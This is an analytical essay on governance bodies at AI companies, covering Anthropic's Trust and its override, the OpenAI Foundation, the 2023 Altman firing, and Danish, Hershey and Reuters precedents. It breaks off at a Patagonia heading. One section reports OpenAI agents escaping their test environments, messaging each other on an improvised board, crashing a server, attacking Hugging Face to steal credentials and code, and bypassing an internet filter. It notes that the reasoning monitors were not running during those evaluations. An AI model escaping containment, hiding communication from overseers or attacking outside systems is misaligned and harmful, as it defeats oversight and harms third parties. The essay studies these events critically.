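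In 2023, Morley and colleagues said that the override "safeguards the interests of stockholders". By the time of the listing, control of the override seems to have passed largely to insiders whose votes have little to do with how much they have invested. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders probably have to agree before anyone can use this "kill switch", including investors who bought stock because it could stop the trustees from doing too much.

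In September 2026, Anthropic asked stockholders to approve the founders' special stock, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The trustees may also have had to approve part of the new structure. If the nominating committee's apparent say over the Trust's fourth seat was new, it reduced the power of Class T stock, and section 242 would have given the Trust a vote on the change. The trustees would then have agreed to reduce their own power.

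The founders could also try a merger. According to UA.News, the prospectus warns that the company's structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid harder, but this doesn't protect the Trust from a merger the founders want. The founders have most of the votes on a merger, and the Trust has none. If all four of the Trust's directors are in office and vote together, they can reject the deal before it goes to a stockholder vote. If one of them votes for the merger, or if a seat is empty and the chief executive can break a tie, the Trust needs a charter clause like the one in *Avatex*.

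The override may change hands again when the founders leave. Libnanews reports that once too few founders remain, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class E expires at the same time, so if only those two classes can override the Trust, nobody could do so afterwards. Anthropic more likely provided a substitute, since The Standard quotes the filing's stated aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" even in cases where Class T stock no longer exists.

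### How the OpenAI Foundation could give up control

OpenAI's investors seem unable to override the Foundation's power to choose directors. They can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. Enlarging the board wouldn't help them, because the Foundation would appoint the added directors too. The memorandum with the California Attorney General also prevents them from using a merger to get around the Foundation, because it requires the Foundation's written approval for any change that "disproportionately and adversely" affects OpenAI's Class N stock, "including by way of merger or otherwise".

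But the Foundation can give up that stock. According to the memorandum, the decision to do so, "if ever, is in the control of the NFP Board", meaning the Foundation's own directors. Anthropic's trustees needed the agreement of other stockholders to convert their share, but the memorandum contains no such condition for the Foundation. If a simple majority decides, the nine directors who also sit on the company's board could give up the stock without the other two, and so end the Foundation's power to dismiss them from that board.

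The memorandum sets no special test for giving up the stock, but it requires the Foundation's directors to support the mission and act with loyalty and care. Giving away control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing would be very hard to defend, but a sale would be easier. Suppose investors offer the Foundation $100 billion and promise to finance new data centers if it lets ordinary stockholders elect the board. The directors could say that the money would pay for medical research and the data centers would bring AI to more people. An attorney general could answer that the mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and that no grant program can replace the power to choose who runs the company building it. A court would probably take the attorney general's argument seriously, but it would also hesitate to overrule directors who had studied the offer and taken advice.

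The attorney general might have only the usual 21 days' notice to prepare that argument. The memorandum's list of changes that require notice doesn't mention giving up the stock, but this would almost certainly count as a change of control, since somebody else would then elect the board. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that giving up one's own stock differs from consenting to something the company does, but that would be a risky basis for not notifying the regulator. According to Bracy, the California attorney general's office confirmed in reply to a public records request that it was already investigating OpenAI.

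If the Foundation gave up OpenAI's Class N stock, it would lose its right to appoint directors and its approval rights over the company's mission, new voting stock and any sale of the company. The safety committee's power to halt a release might survive, because the memorandum doesn't tie that power to the stock. But the board would answer to investors, and the Foundation could no longer replace directors who ignored the committee.

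### Should anyone be able to override a purpose body?

A purpose body, such as five trustees who choose their own successors, might come to favor a government, a rival company or its members' own careers, and a court might never hear a case about it. An override lets others correct that without waiting for a judge. Even AI Lab Watch accepted that some other group might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, and it objected only to the secrecy.

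Investors also want to know that a few strangers don't have unchecked power over their investment. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Israel may have had other reasons for his answer, but an override makes it easier to believe.

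If an override depends only on votes, stockholders can use it against trustees who are right, such as those who chose directors willing to delay a dangerous model, as easily as against a trustee who took bribes. A supermajority requirement protects a minority that disagrees, but a long delay would cost every investor money, so 85% of them might agree quite quickly. The founders' separate vote under the old threshold was probably a better protection, provided the founders cared more about the mission than other stockholders did.

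Giving the override to founders and employees has a different weakness. The founders would have no reason to remove trustees who have grown too close to them. An outside investor might have one, but apparently can't act without the founders. The override could still protect Anthropic from trustees who make mistakes, such as dismissing a good chief executive in a panic. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor worries that founder control will in effect surpass the Trust's power. The professor calls the Trust the best remaining way to hold an AI company's leaders to their stated mission, admits that this is faint praise, and wants Anthropic to preserve the Trust's full powers.

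An override could do less damage if its terms were narrower. Stockholders could be allowed to remove the trustees but not abolish the Trust, with a university or a court choosing the replacements. They could also be required to show misconduct, or to wait six months for their vote to take effect, so that nobody could use the override to rush out a particular model. Each of these limits would make investors a little less comfortable, and six months would be a long time to leave corrupt trustees in place.

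OpenAI's structure has the opposite fault. If the Foundation's directors came to serve the company's managers, stockholders could not vote to end their power. The attorneys general would have to sue, which would take far longer than a vote and would succeed only if they persuaded a judge that the Foundation had failed in its duty.

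## When purpose and commercial pressure met at AI companies

A purpose body has legal power to do something if a court would uphold it. That power is usable if the result would also survive the reactions of employees, suppliers, customers and investors, most of whom are free to leave. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) similarly distinguishes having the right to intervene from actually intervening. Charters and trust agreements mostly settle legal power, but usable power can be judged only from how people act. Purpose bodies at leading AI companies have openly used their strongest power only once, at OpenAI in 2023.

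### OpenAI, November 17 to 21, 2023

OpenAI's board had about as much legal power as a board can have. The nonprofit's directors governed the for-profit company themselves and chose their own successors. Investors had no votes, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. The six directors were Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) stated that the independent directors held no equity in the company.

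On Friday, November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he "was not consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work, but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit within hours, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023). By evening three more people were leaving, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI after board finds he wasn’t ‘consistently candid’* (2023).

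On Saturday, investors pushed for Altman's return, and executives pressed the board to explain why it had dismissed him. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices.

On Sunday, Altman went back to the office with a visitor's badge to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Over the same few days they asked Dario Amodei whether he would lead a merged OpenAI and Anthropic, and he declined. Late on Sunday night, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group.

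On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. The signers wrote that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". About 500 people had signed by the morning, and the total later passed 700 out of roughly 770 employees. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

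Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

Many of the people who signed the letter had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing to let employees sell shares to outside investors at a reported valuation of about $86 billion, almost three times the $29 billion valuation from earlier in the year. Few investors would have paid that for a company that had lost its chief executive and most of its staff. The sale went through in February 2024, after Altman's return.

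### The review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. When it finished in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

According to OpenAI's summary, a loss of trust between the directors and Altman led to his dismissal. Taylor told reporters that worries about product safety, security or the company's finances had not caused it. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported that WilmerHale had found his removal unwarranted, which goes further than the summary. By the summary's wording, the directors could have either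 dismissed Altman or kept him.

The review's finding that the cause was trust and not safety is less reassuring than it sounds, because part-time directors learn about safety mainly from the chief executive and the people who report to him. If they can't believe what he tells them, they can't judge whether the company's products are safe. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Her account is compatible with the review, because the directors could have lost confidence in their ability to oversee the company without being worried about a particular product.

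Outsiders can't settle the matter from a summary. The deal that brought Altman back also created the board that commissioned the review. This is a good reason to want the full report, though it doesn't mean the lawyers were wrong.

### Why the directors gave in

*Developments in the Law*, the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI that contains the article on amoral drift, gives two reasons for Altman's return to OpenAI: Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier, and OpenAI could not replace its workforce. Microsoft and the staff depended on each other. Employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Microsoft could make that offer because it owned the computers and held rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed nearly the same work. But several senior people resigned on the Friday, two days before Microsoft offered anyone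 a job, so loyalty to Altman, or anger at how the board had treated him, was evidently enough for them.

The share sale gave employees with no strong feelings about Altman a reason to sign the letter, but it doesn't show how many signed for the money. An employee may have signed to protect a payout, because they believed Altman was good for the mission, or to avoid standing out after 700 colleagues had signed. Most signers probably had more than one reason.

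Another explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had rushed, without warning the people who mattered most, investigating fully or letting Altman answer their concerns. Taylor said the directors hadn't foreseen the turmoil that followed. If this explanation is right, a board with a willing successor, a written explanation and Microsoft's support might have succeeded. The directors could reply that telling Microsoft or the staff in advance would have given Altman time to organize against them. Any board in their position would face that difficulty, but it doesn't explain why they still gave no detailed reasons after the announcement, when secrecy no longer helped them.

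Fan and Nguyen argue in a law review article on AI startups that pairing a nonprofit with a for-profit company led to friction on the board, a "management coup" and later the departure of researchers from the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. They propose legally requiring AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a committee might have given the directors better evidence to show employees, but it would not have stopped employees from leaving.

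All of these pressures probably contributed, but they explain only why outsiders and staff wanted Altman back. The directors owned no shares, apart perhaps from Sutskever, and nobody could outvote them. By Monday, though, they had to choose between Altman at OpenAI under a new nonprofit board and Altman at Microsoft with most of the staff and no nonprofit above them. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer the first.

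This matters for Anthropic's Trust because its design relies on people with no financial stake. They are hard to bribe, but a threat to move the technology somewhere less accountable works on them because they care about the company's purpose. If most of Anthropic's researchers threatened to follow Dario Amodei to a competitor, the trustees would face the same choice.

The directors still got the investigation, one of them kept his seat, and Altman stayed off the board for almost four months. But in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026) that the dismissal had left safety worse off. His judgment depends on what would have happened if the board had never acted, which nobody knows. Some of the safety-minded researchers who later left might have gone anyway.

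### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Unlike OpenAI's board, which had legal power that it couldn't use, DeepMind's founders tried to acquire legal power after they had sold their London AI company to Google in 2014.

DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for years for more autonomy. They proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In April 2021, they told staff that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind remained part of Google, and an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives reviewed its research.

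By then Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and paid its bills. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind's leaders could have threatened to resign, as OpenAI's employees later did, but no other company was publicly offering to hire everyone and supply the computers. Google had little reason to give up control of research it had already bought. A founder who wants a purpose body therefore needs to create it before the company depends on one owner's money, as Anthropic's founders did.

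The episode does not reveal whether an independent DeepMind would have behaved differently. It would still have needed somebody to pay for its computing.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company calling this a "first-of-its-kind public commitment". On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a new policy. *The Trust*, an unsigned web essay, says the company would now stop only if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was material. The essay is weak evidence by itself, but Semafor also reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

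Suppose Anthropic is a month behind a rival and finds that its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon. If its safeguards are inadequate, the old policy would have required the company to stop, but the new one lets it continue because it isn't in the lead.

Anthropic gave three reasons, according to the essay: the old thresholds were ambiguous, which muddled the public case for safety; politicians hostile to regulation had made the pledge an easy target; and the strictest safeguards required the whole industry to act together. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, reportedly added that the pledge had put pressure on teams to play down what their models could do. If that is right, the old promise was doing some harm, since a rule that stops work whenever a test finds danger gives people a reason not to find it. Using better testers, or outside ones, would have been another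 way to address this.

A commercial explanation fits equally well. Pausing would have cost Anthropic far more in 2026 than in 2023, and the company was a few months from filing for a stock market listing. According to thezvi, its prospectus indicates that Anthropic will not slow down by itself and that most of its proposals for pacing AI development depend on the rest of the industry joining in. If every developer takes this position, none will stop. A company would take it if it sincerely believed its rivals were more dangerous, or if it didn't want to lose sales.

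Anthropic's management and board controlled the policy. Under the version then in force, the company had to consult the Trust about changes, so the trustees presumably knew about this one in advance. They have not said publicly what they advised. The public record does not show whether they agreed with the change, objected and were overruled, or had little time to consider it.

The Trust also wasn't using all its legal power in February, because it hadn't filled every seat it was entitled to. Its directors did not become a majority until seven weeks after the pledge ended. A full set of Trust directors might have approved the new policy anyway. The Trust had chosen its directors for their judgment, and there is no public evidence that it asked candidates about the pledge.

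### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same week, Anthropic refused a US government demand to allow any lawful use of its Claude models. The company had a defense department contract worth up to $200 million, but it barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday, February 27, to accept the demand. If Amodei refused, Anthropic could lose the contract and be labeled a "supply chain risk", a designation normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Officials also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies for national security.

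Amodei refused publicly, saying the company could not in good conscience agree. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic challenged it in court in March.

Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had dropped its pledge under pressure from the Pentagon. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic had probably started rewriting its long safety policy well before the ultimatum. It also held firm on the Pentagon's actual demand, which was about how the military could use Claude, whereas the pledge was about when Anthropic would stop developing new models.

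The refusal is some of the better evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle. The contract was small, equal to about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation put much more at risk, because companies that sell to the military might have had to stop using Claude in that work. But a public stand against surveillance could attract customers and help recruit researchers, so the decision may have made commercial sense too.

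The episode shows very little about the Trust, because a body set up to protect a company's purpose isn't really tested when managers do what it would have wanted. Amodei announced the decision and defended it. There is no public sign that the trustees took part, even though one had worked at the National Security Council and another was a former judge. They may have advised him privately, or they may have had nothing to add because the founders had already chosen the mission over the contract.

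OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's deadline. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked whether the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee reviewed that contract, which OpenAI could easily disclose.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's hardest test of 2026 began in May, when AI agents it was training and testing escaped their isolated environments and started leaving messages for one another on an improvised board. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report and other sources, some employees noticed the messages that month but didn't understand what they meant.

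On June 27, security response staff connected suspicious activity to an evaluation of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed the evaluations on July 7. The following weekend, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials and private code. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these evaluations.

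In August, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation as its next model, Astra, approached the level of hacking ability that the company calls critical. It promised new safeguards on August 18 and restarted its largest training run ten days later.

A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

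Days later, Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. The company kept the product line, and thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2 when he reviewed Anthropic's prospectus that autumn.

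These decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race, which suggests that it sometimes puts safety first, but they don't establish that the Foundation made it do so. OpenAI announced the pauses as its own decisions. Its safety committee had the power to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it isn't publicly known whether the committee ordered the halt, recommended it or heard about it afterwards. OpenAI has described only a narrower role for the committee, which would oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

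The decisions also don't prove that OpenAI ignored money. Few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its authority, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. In September, safety and commercial interest favored roughly the same decisions. The decisions in June and July are harder for OpenAI to explain, because stopping the evaluation then would have lost OpenAI time, and no outsider had yet complained.

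### Is OpenAI keeping its promises to the states?

Not For Private Gain published its complaint in September 2026, before the second pause. The campaign isn't neutral, having opposed OpenAI's restructuring from the start. But it checked the company against each of the 20 commitments that California and Delaware had obtained, and it was more restrained in its ratings than in its commentary.

| Not For Private Gain's rating | Number of commitments | Examples |
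| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still holds OpenAI's Class N stock; the safety committee has delayed models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; yearly training for directors who serve on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Independent board committees; a public report on the mission |
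| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; giving the Foundation enough staff; a majority of independent directors |

The campaign declared no definite breaches. It marked eight commitments as "presumed" compliant because it had no sign that OpenAI had broken them, and outsiders can check few of them.

The most serious charge concerns the rule that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that this calls into question whether OpenAI is following the rule. The first claim is strong, given what the staff knew by July 4. The second doesn't follow as easily, because people can make bad safety decisions through haste or misunderstanding without thinking about stockholders. A breach would depend on the directors' reasons, which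 nobody outside OpenAI knows.

It is also unclear whether any director took part. The rule binds directors, but employees seem to have decided to continue the evaluation in June and to restart it in July. This is a weakness in the commitment itself, because a company can comply fully if staff never bring difficult questions to the board. The Foundation could reduce the problem by listing which kinds of incident staff must report to its committee, and how quickly.

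The complaint also compares two of OpenAI's policies. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for judging whether a model is safe, covers models that the company uses only internally. It calls for stopping development once a model becomes critically dangerous. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, but it gave Astra the critical rating without doing so. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European rules. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the second policy, but that policy applies mainly to models released to outsiders, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

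OpenAI had answered part of this before the complaint appeared by calling the attack a warning shot, publishing a technical report and promising to revise the Preparedness Framework. The campaign gave it credit for the promise but objected that the revision should have come before a serious incident. The complaint also criticized the Foundation for not having appointed a second director who does not also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment later in September largely resolved that criticism, but OpenAI had to fill the position by late October anyway, so the complaint may not have influenced the appointment.

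### Do they all follow the market?

Maroussia Lévesque used this kind of record to compare the structure and conduct of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three companies have similar missions but very different legal forms, from Google's conventional corporation to Anthropic's Trust, and OpenAI has changed its form twice. If the form matters, the companies should behave differently when public benefit and profit conflict, and OpenAI's conduct should change along with its structure. Lévesque found that the companies' conduct differed much less than their structures. She concluded that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest.

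Two weeks before the study was published, a notice by Lévesque (2026), *Coming Soon*, stated the finding more cautiously, saying that structure alone does not make companies act on their missions. She expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further, although they also give activists new tools, because a listed company has to disclose more and its stockholders can press it on those disclosures.

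The cautious version is well supported, since OpenAI's board had every legal advantage in 2023 and lost in four days. Anyone defending the stronger version, that the companies settle *any* tension in favor of money, has to explain Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, the model that OpenAI shelved, and the delays that Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, described in court. They can say that each of these was good for business in the long run, which may be true, but an argument that treats every costly act of restraint as hidden self-interest can't be tested.

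The comparison also covers only three companies, which compete for the same researchers, chips and investors. If all three face the same pressure, they may act alike even if a purpose body changed some marginal decisions. A study of public conduct would miss many of those changes.

People who think purpose bodies work mainly reply that a power can shape decisions without anyone using it. Suppose two companies each plan ten releases. At one, managers expect the safety committee to reject careless work, so they fix three of the releases before submitting them. At the other, managers expect the committee to approve anything, so they fix none. Both committees approve all ten, and an outsider who looks only at approvals would think the committees equally passive.

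Robert Weissman of Public Citizen drew the opposite conclusion in 2025. He called the nonprofit's control illusory in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values" on the company. Kolter testified about delays seven months later but gave no dates, so some of them may have come after Weissman spoke. But the public learned about the delays only because Elon Musk had sued, which suggests that a lack of evidence means little when almost nothing is published. Altman's dismissal was better evidence for Weissman's view, because the nonprofit tried to impose its judgment and failed.

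An unused power deters managers only if they expect the purpose body to find out, act and win. The Hugging Face attack casts doubt on the first condition, because managers didn't know the attack was happening and so couldn't have been restrained by fear of the committee's reaction to it. The events of 2023 weakened the expectation that the body would win, at least for dismissals, because Altman and any OpenAI director who considers removing him know what the staff did last time.

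Boards may find it easier to use smaller powers, such as delaying a model's release, than to dismiss a chief executive. Kolter reported no resistance to his committee's delays, and 700 people seem unlikely to resign over a model released two weeks late. Dismissing a popular chief executive gives employees a single event to unite against. Delays can help a company test each model more carefully, but they will not do much about a chief executive whom the directors don't trust.

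Anthropic's Trust has no comparable public record. Its trustees have elected directors, but they aren't known to have removed one or to have changed a decision about a model. Defenders can argue that Anthropic's managers already act with the Trust in mind. The company could support that claim by publishing what the trustees advised on the February policy, or by describing plans that managers changed after hearing from the trustees.

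The same argument applies to the trustees. If an unused power can make Anthropic's managers more careful about safety, an unused override can make the trustees more careful not to upset the people who hold it. Neither effect would leave public evidence.

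## What older trust- and foundation-controlled companies show

Anthropic's Trust is three years old and OpenAI's present structure is barely one, but foundations elsewhere have controlled companies for generations. The Danish brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to secure his brewery's future and pay for scientific research, and many other Danish founders copied him. Foundations now control nearly 1,000 Danish companies, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*, and companies in which they hold large stakes make up half of the C20, an index of Denmark's biggest listed companies.

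### How Danish foundation-owned companies perform

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a company. The foundation itself has no owners, and except in bankruptcy nobody can dissolve it while its purpose remains valid. Standard economic theory predicts that companies owned this way will do badly, because the people in charge don't share in the profits and no bidder can take the company away from them.

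Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has tested that prediction for three decades. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others a year from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers adjusted for size, industry and financial results. They also separately compared the foundation-owned companies with large companies and with companies in which a family owned at least 5%.

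| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Difference after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% | Not calculated |
| Share that closed or merged into another company | 1.5% | 2.8% | Lower, but not clearly lower than at family companies |
| Owners' equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | 11 points higher; 6 points higher than at family companies |
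| Senior managers leaving per company each year | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 fewer; 0.03 fewer than at family companies |

The equity figures are the study's main evidence on risk. A company with more equity has less debt, so it can survive more bad years before its lenders force it to close.

Foundation-owned companies lost more managers each year, but only because they employed more. After adjustment, they kept their managers longer, except when the company lost money. In the year after a loss, a foundation-owned company had about 0.11 extra departures, compared with 0.03 at other companies. Thomsen and his co-authors suggest that families find it hard to dismiss their own relatives, a problem foundation boards don't have. Among large companies, though, the difference in departures after a loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

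The 2018 study did not test profitability, but Thomsen's other work did. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) studied Denmark's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. *Do companies need owners?* (Thomsen and Rose, 2002) found that listed foundation-owned companies were at least as efficient as other listed companies after adjusting for risk. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* reports more recent results that Thomsen presented for 318 listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies were more profitable than family- and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries.

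Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that a company can prosper when the people who control it have no personal claim on its profits, but weaker evidence that the foundation is why it prospers.

### What selection leaves open

The survival figures make foundation-owned companies look more durable than they are, because a founder often creates the foundation about 30 years after starting the company, and companies that failed before then never had the chance to become foundation-owned. It is fairer to compare only companies that reached the age of 30. Of those, about 70% of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at 60, compared with 20% of the others.

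That is still a large gap, but founders also choose which companies to give to a foundation. A founder of a cautious, stable company may prefer a foundation because it suits that kind of business, and the company would then have survived anyway. Thomsen and his co-authors acknowledge this and say that separating the effect of foundation ownership from founders' choices would take a different kind of study. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quoted Thomsen saying that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies, which is more than the published survival figures support.

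Foundations also helped pay for this research. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Corrigendum*, disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had funded the project behind the 2018 study. The Carlsberg Foundation gave Thomsen a further grant of about a million Danish kroner in 2020. The funding doesn't make the results wrong, and the study reported some comparisons that did not favor foundations. But Thomsen wrote much of the literature, which Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, describe as limited.

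A bigger problem with applying these results to AI is that an industrial foundation's most important goal is to preserve its company. The 2018 study left out foundations for which business came second to charity, so a company that survived and made money was doing most of what its foundation wanted. Anthropic's Trust might one day have to favor directors who would give up revenue, and no study of profits or survival can show whether a purpose body would do that. Suppose a foundation must keep a newspaper independent, and the editors drop an investigation to please an advertiser. The newspaper's profits and chances of survival might both improve, even though the foundation had failed to keep it independent.

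### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, but has about 77% of the votes because its shares carry extra voting rights. The foundation's purposes are to give the company a stable basis and to support science and humanitarian causes.

By 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing American customers to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The company announced in May that its chief executive would leave. In October the board wanted to add some new skills and keep most of its members, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. On October 21 the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would step down. Stockholders elected the foundation's candidates on November 14. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive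 of the company who already chaired the foundation.

The whole change took 24 days. Anthropic's Trust, by comparison, left a single board seat empty for at least four months in 2026. The foundation had the advantages of a candidate who knew the business, an investment company with its own professional staff, and enough votes to make resistance pointless. The employees did not threaten to follow the old board to a competitor.

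However, the foundation used its power because the business was performing badly. An ordinary controlling investor might have done the same, and most other stockholders also wanted the share price to recover. The case is good evidence that a purpose body can replace a board quickly, but little evidence of what happens when the purpose body wants something that costs investors money. The foundation's chair will also have to judge his own work if the new board fails, as with OpenAI's shared directors.

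### Hershey and an enforcer with other concerns

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, left most of his fortune to a trust for a boarding school for poor children. In 2002 the trust held about a third of the Hershey Company's stock and about 77% of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in that one company, so trustees who cared only about the school had a good reason to sell and spread the risk. In July the trustees announced they were looking for a buyer.

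The company's factories supported much of the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania. Residents, workers and former pupils protested, and the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. The court issued a temporary order in September. The trustees then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, and within months most of them had left the board. Pennsylvania later passed a law that made a similar sale harder.

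In a 2008 article in the Columbia Law Review, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost Hershey's stockholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust itself. The stock had risen from $62.50 to $78.30 when the trustees announced their plan to sell, and it fell to $65 after they abandoned it. On Klick and Sitkoff's account, the attorney general, whose job was to protect a charity for children, made that charity poorer in order to protect a town. The attorney general's defenders could answer that Milton Hershey had built the town as well as the school and would not have wanted to harm either.

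This case supports part of the argument for OpenAI's arrangement, because a determined attorney general stopped a multibillion-dollar deal within weeks. It also suggests that an attorney general might be more likely to act when the harm is easy to explain to voters. If OpenAI planned to move its headquarters out of California, the loss of local jobs would be easier to explain than a subtle weakening of the Foundation's safety committee.

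### The Reuters share and a principle its guardians waived

The news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984. To protect its journalism, it created the Reuters Founders Share Company, whose directors act as trustees of principles that date from 1941. Under the principles, Reuters must maintain its independence, integrity and freedom from bias, and must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. The Founders Share Company held a single share with which it could outvote all other shareholders if somebody tried to take control of Reuters or change the provisions that protected the principles.

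The Founders Share gives its holder a veto over a short list of easily recognized events. Unlike Anthropic's Class T stock, it does not elect the company's directors, and it has no say in ordinary business. Trustees can tell whether somebody has bought a large block of stock without knowing everything that managers know. They would have a much harder time telling whether a company had tested an AI model properly.

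In 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, offered to buy Reuters. The principles seemed to rule out the sale because one family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own most of the combined business. The trustees approved the deal after Woodbridge agreed to support the principles, and Woodbridge now owns about 70% of Thomson Reuters.

The trustees may have judged correctly that a rich, patient owner would protect the newsroom better than scattered investors could. But they alone decided to set aside the rule against control by one interest, which the share was created partly to enforce, as one of its main purposes. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could reason the same way about giving up OpenAI's Class N stock, though two attorneys general could challenge them in court.

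### Votes without money at Patagonia

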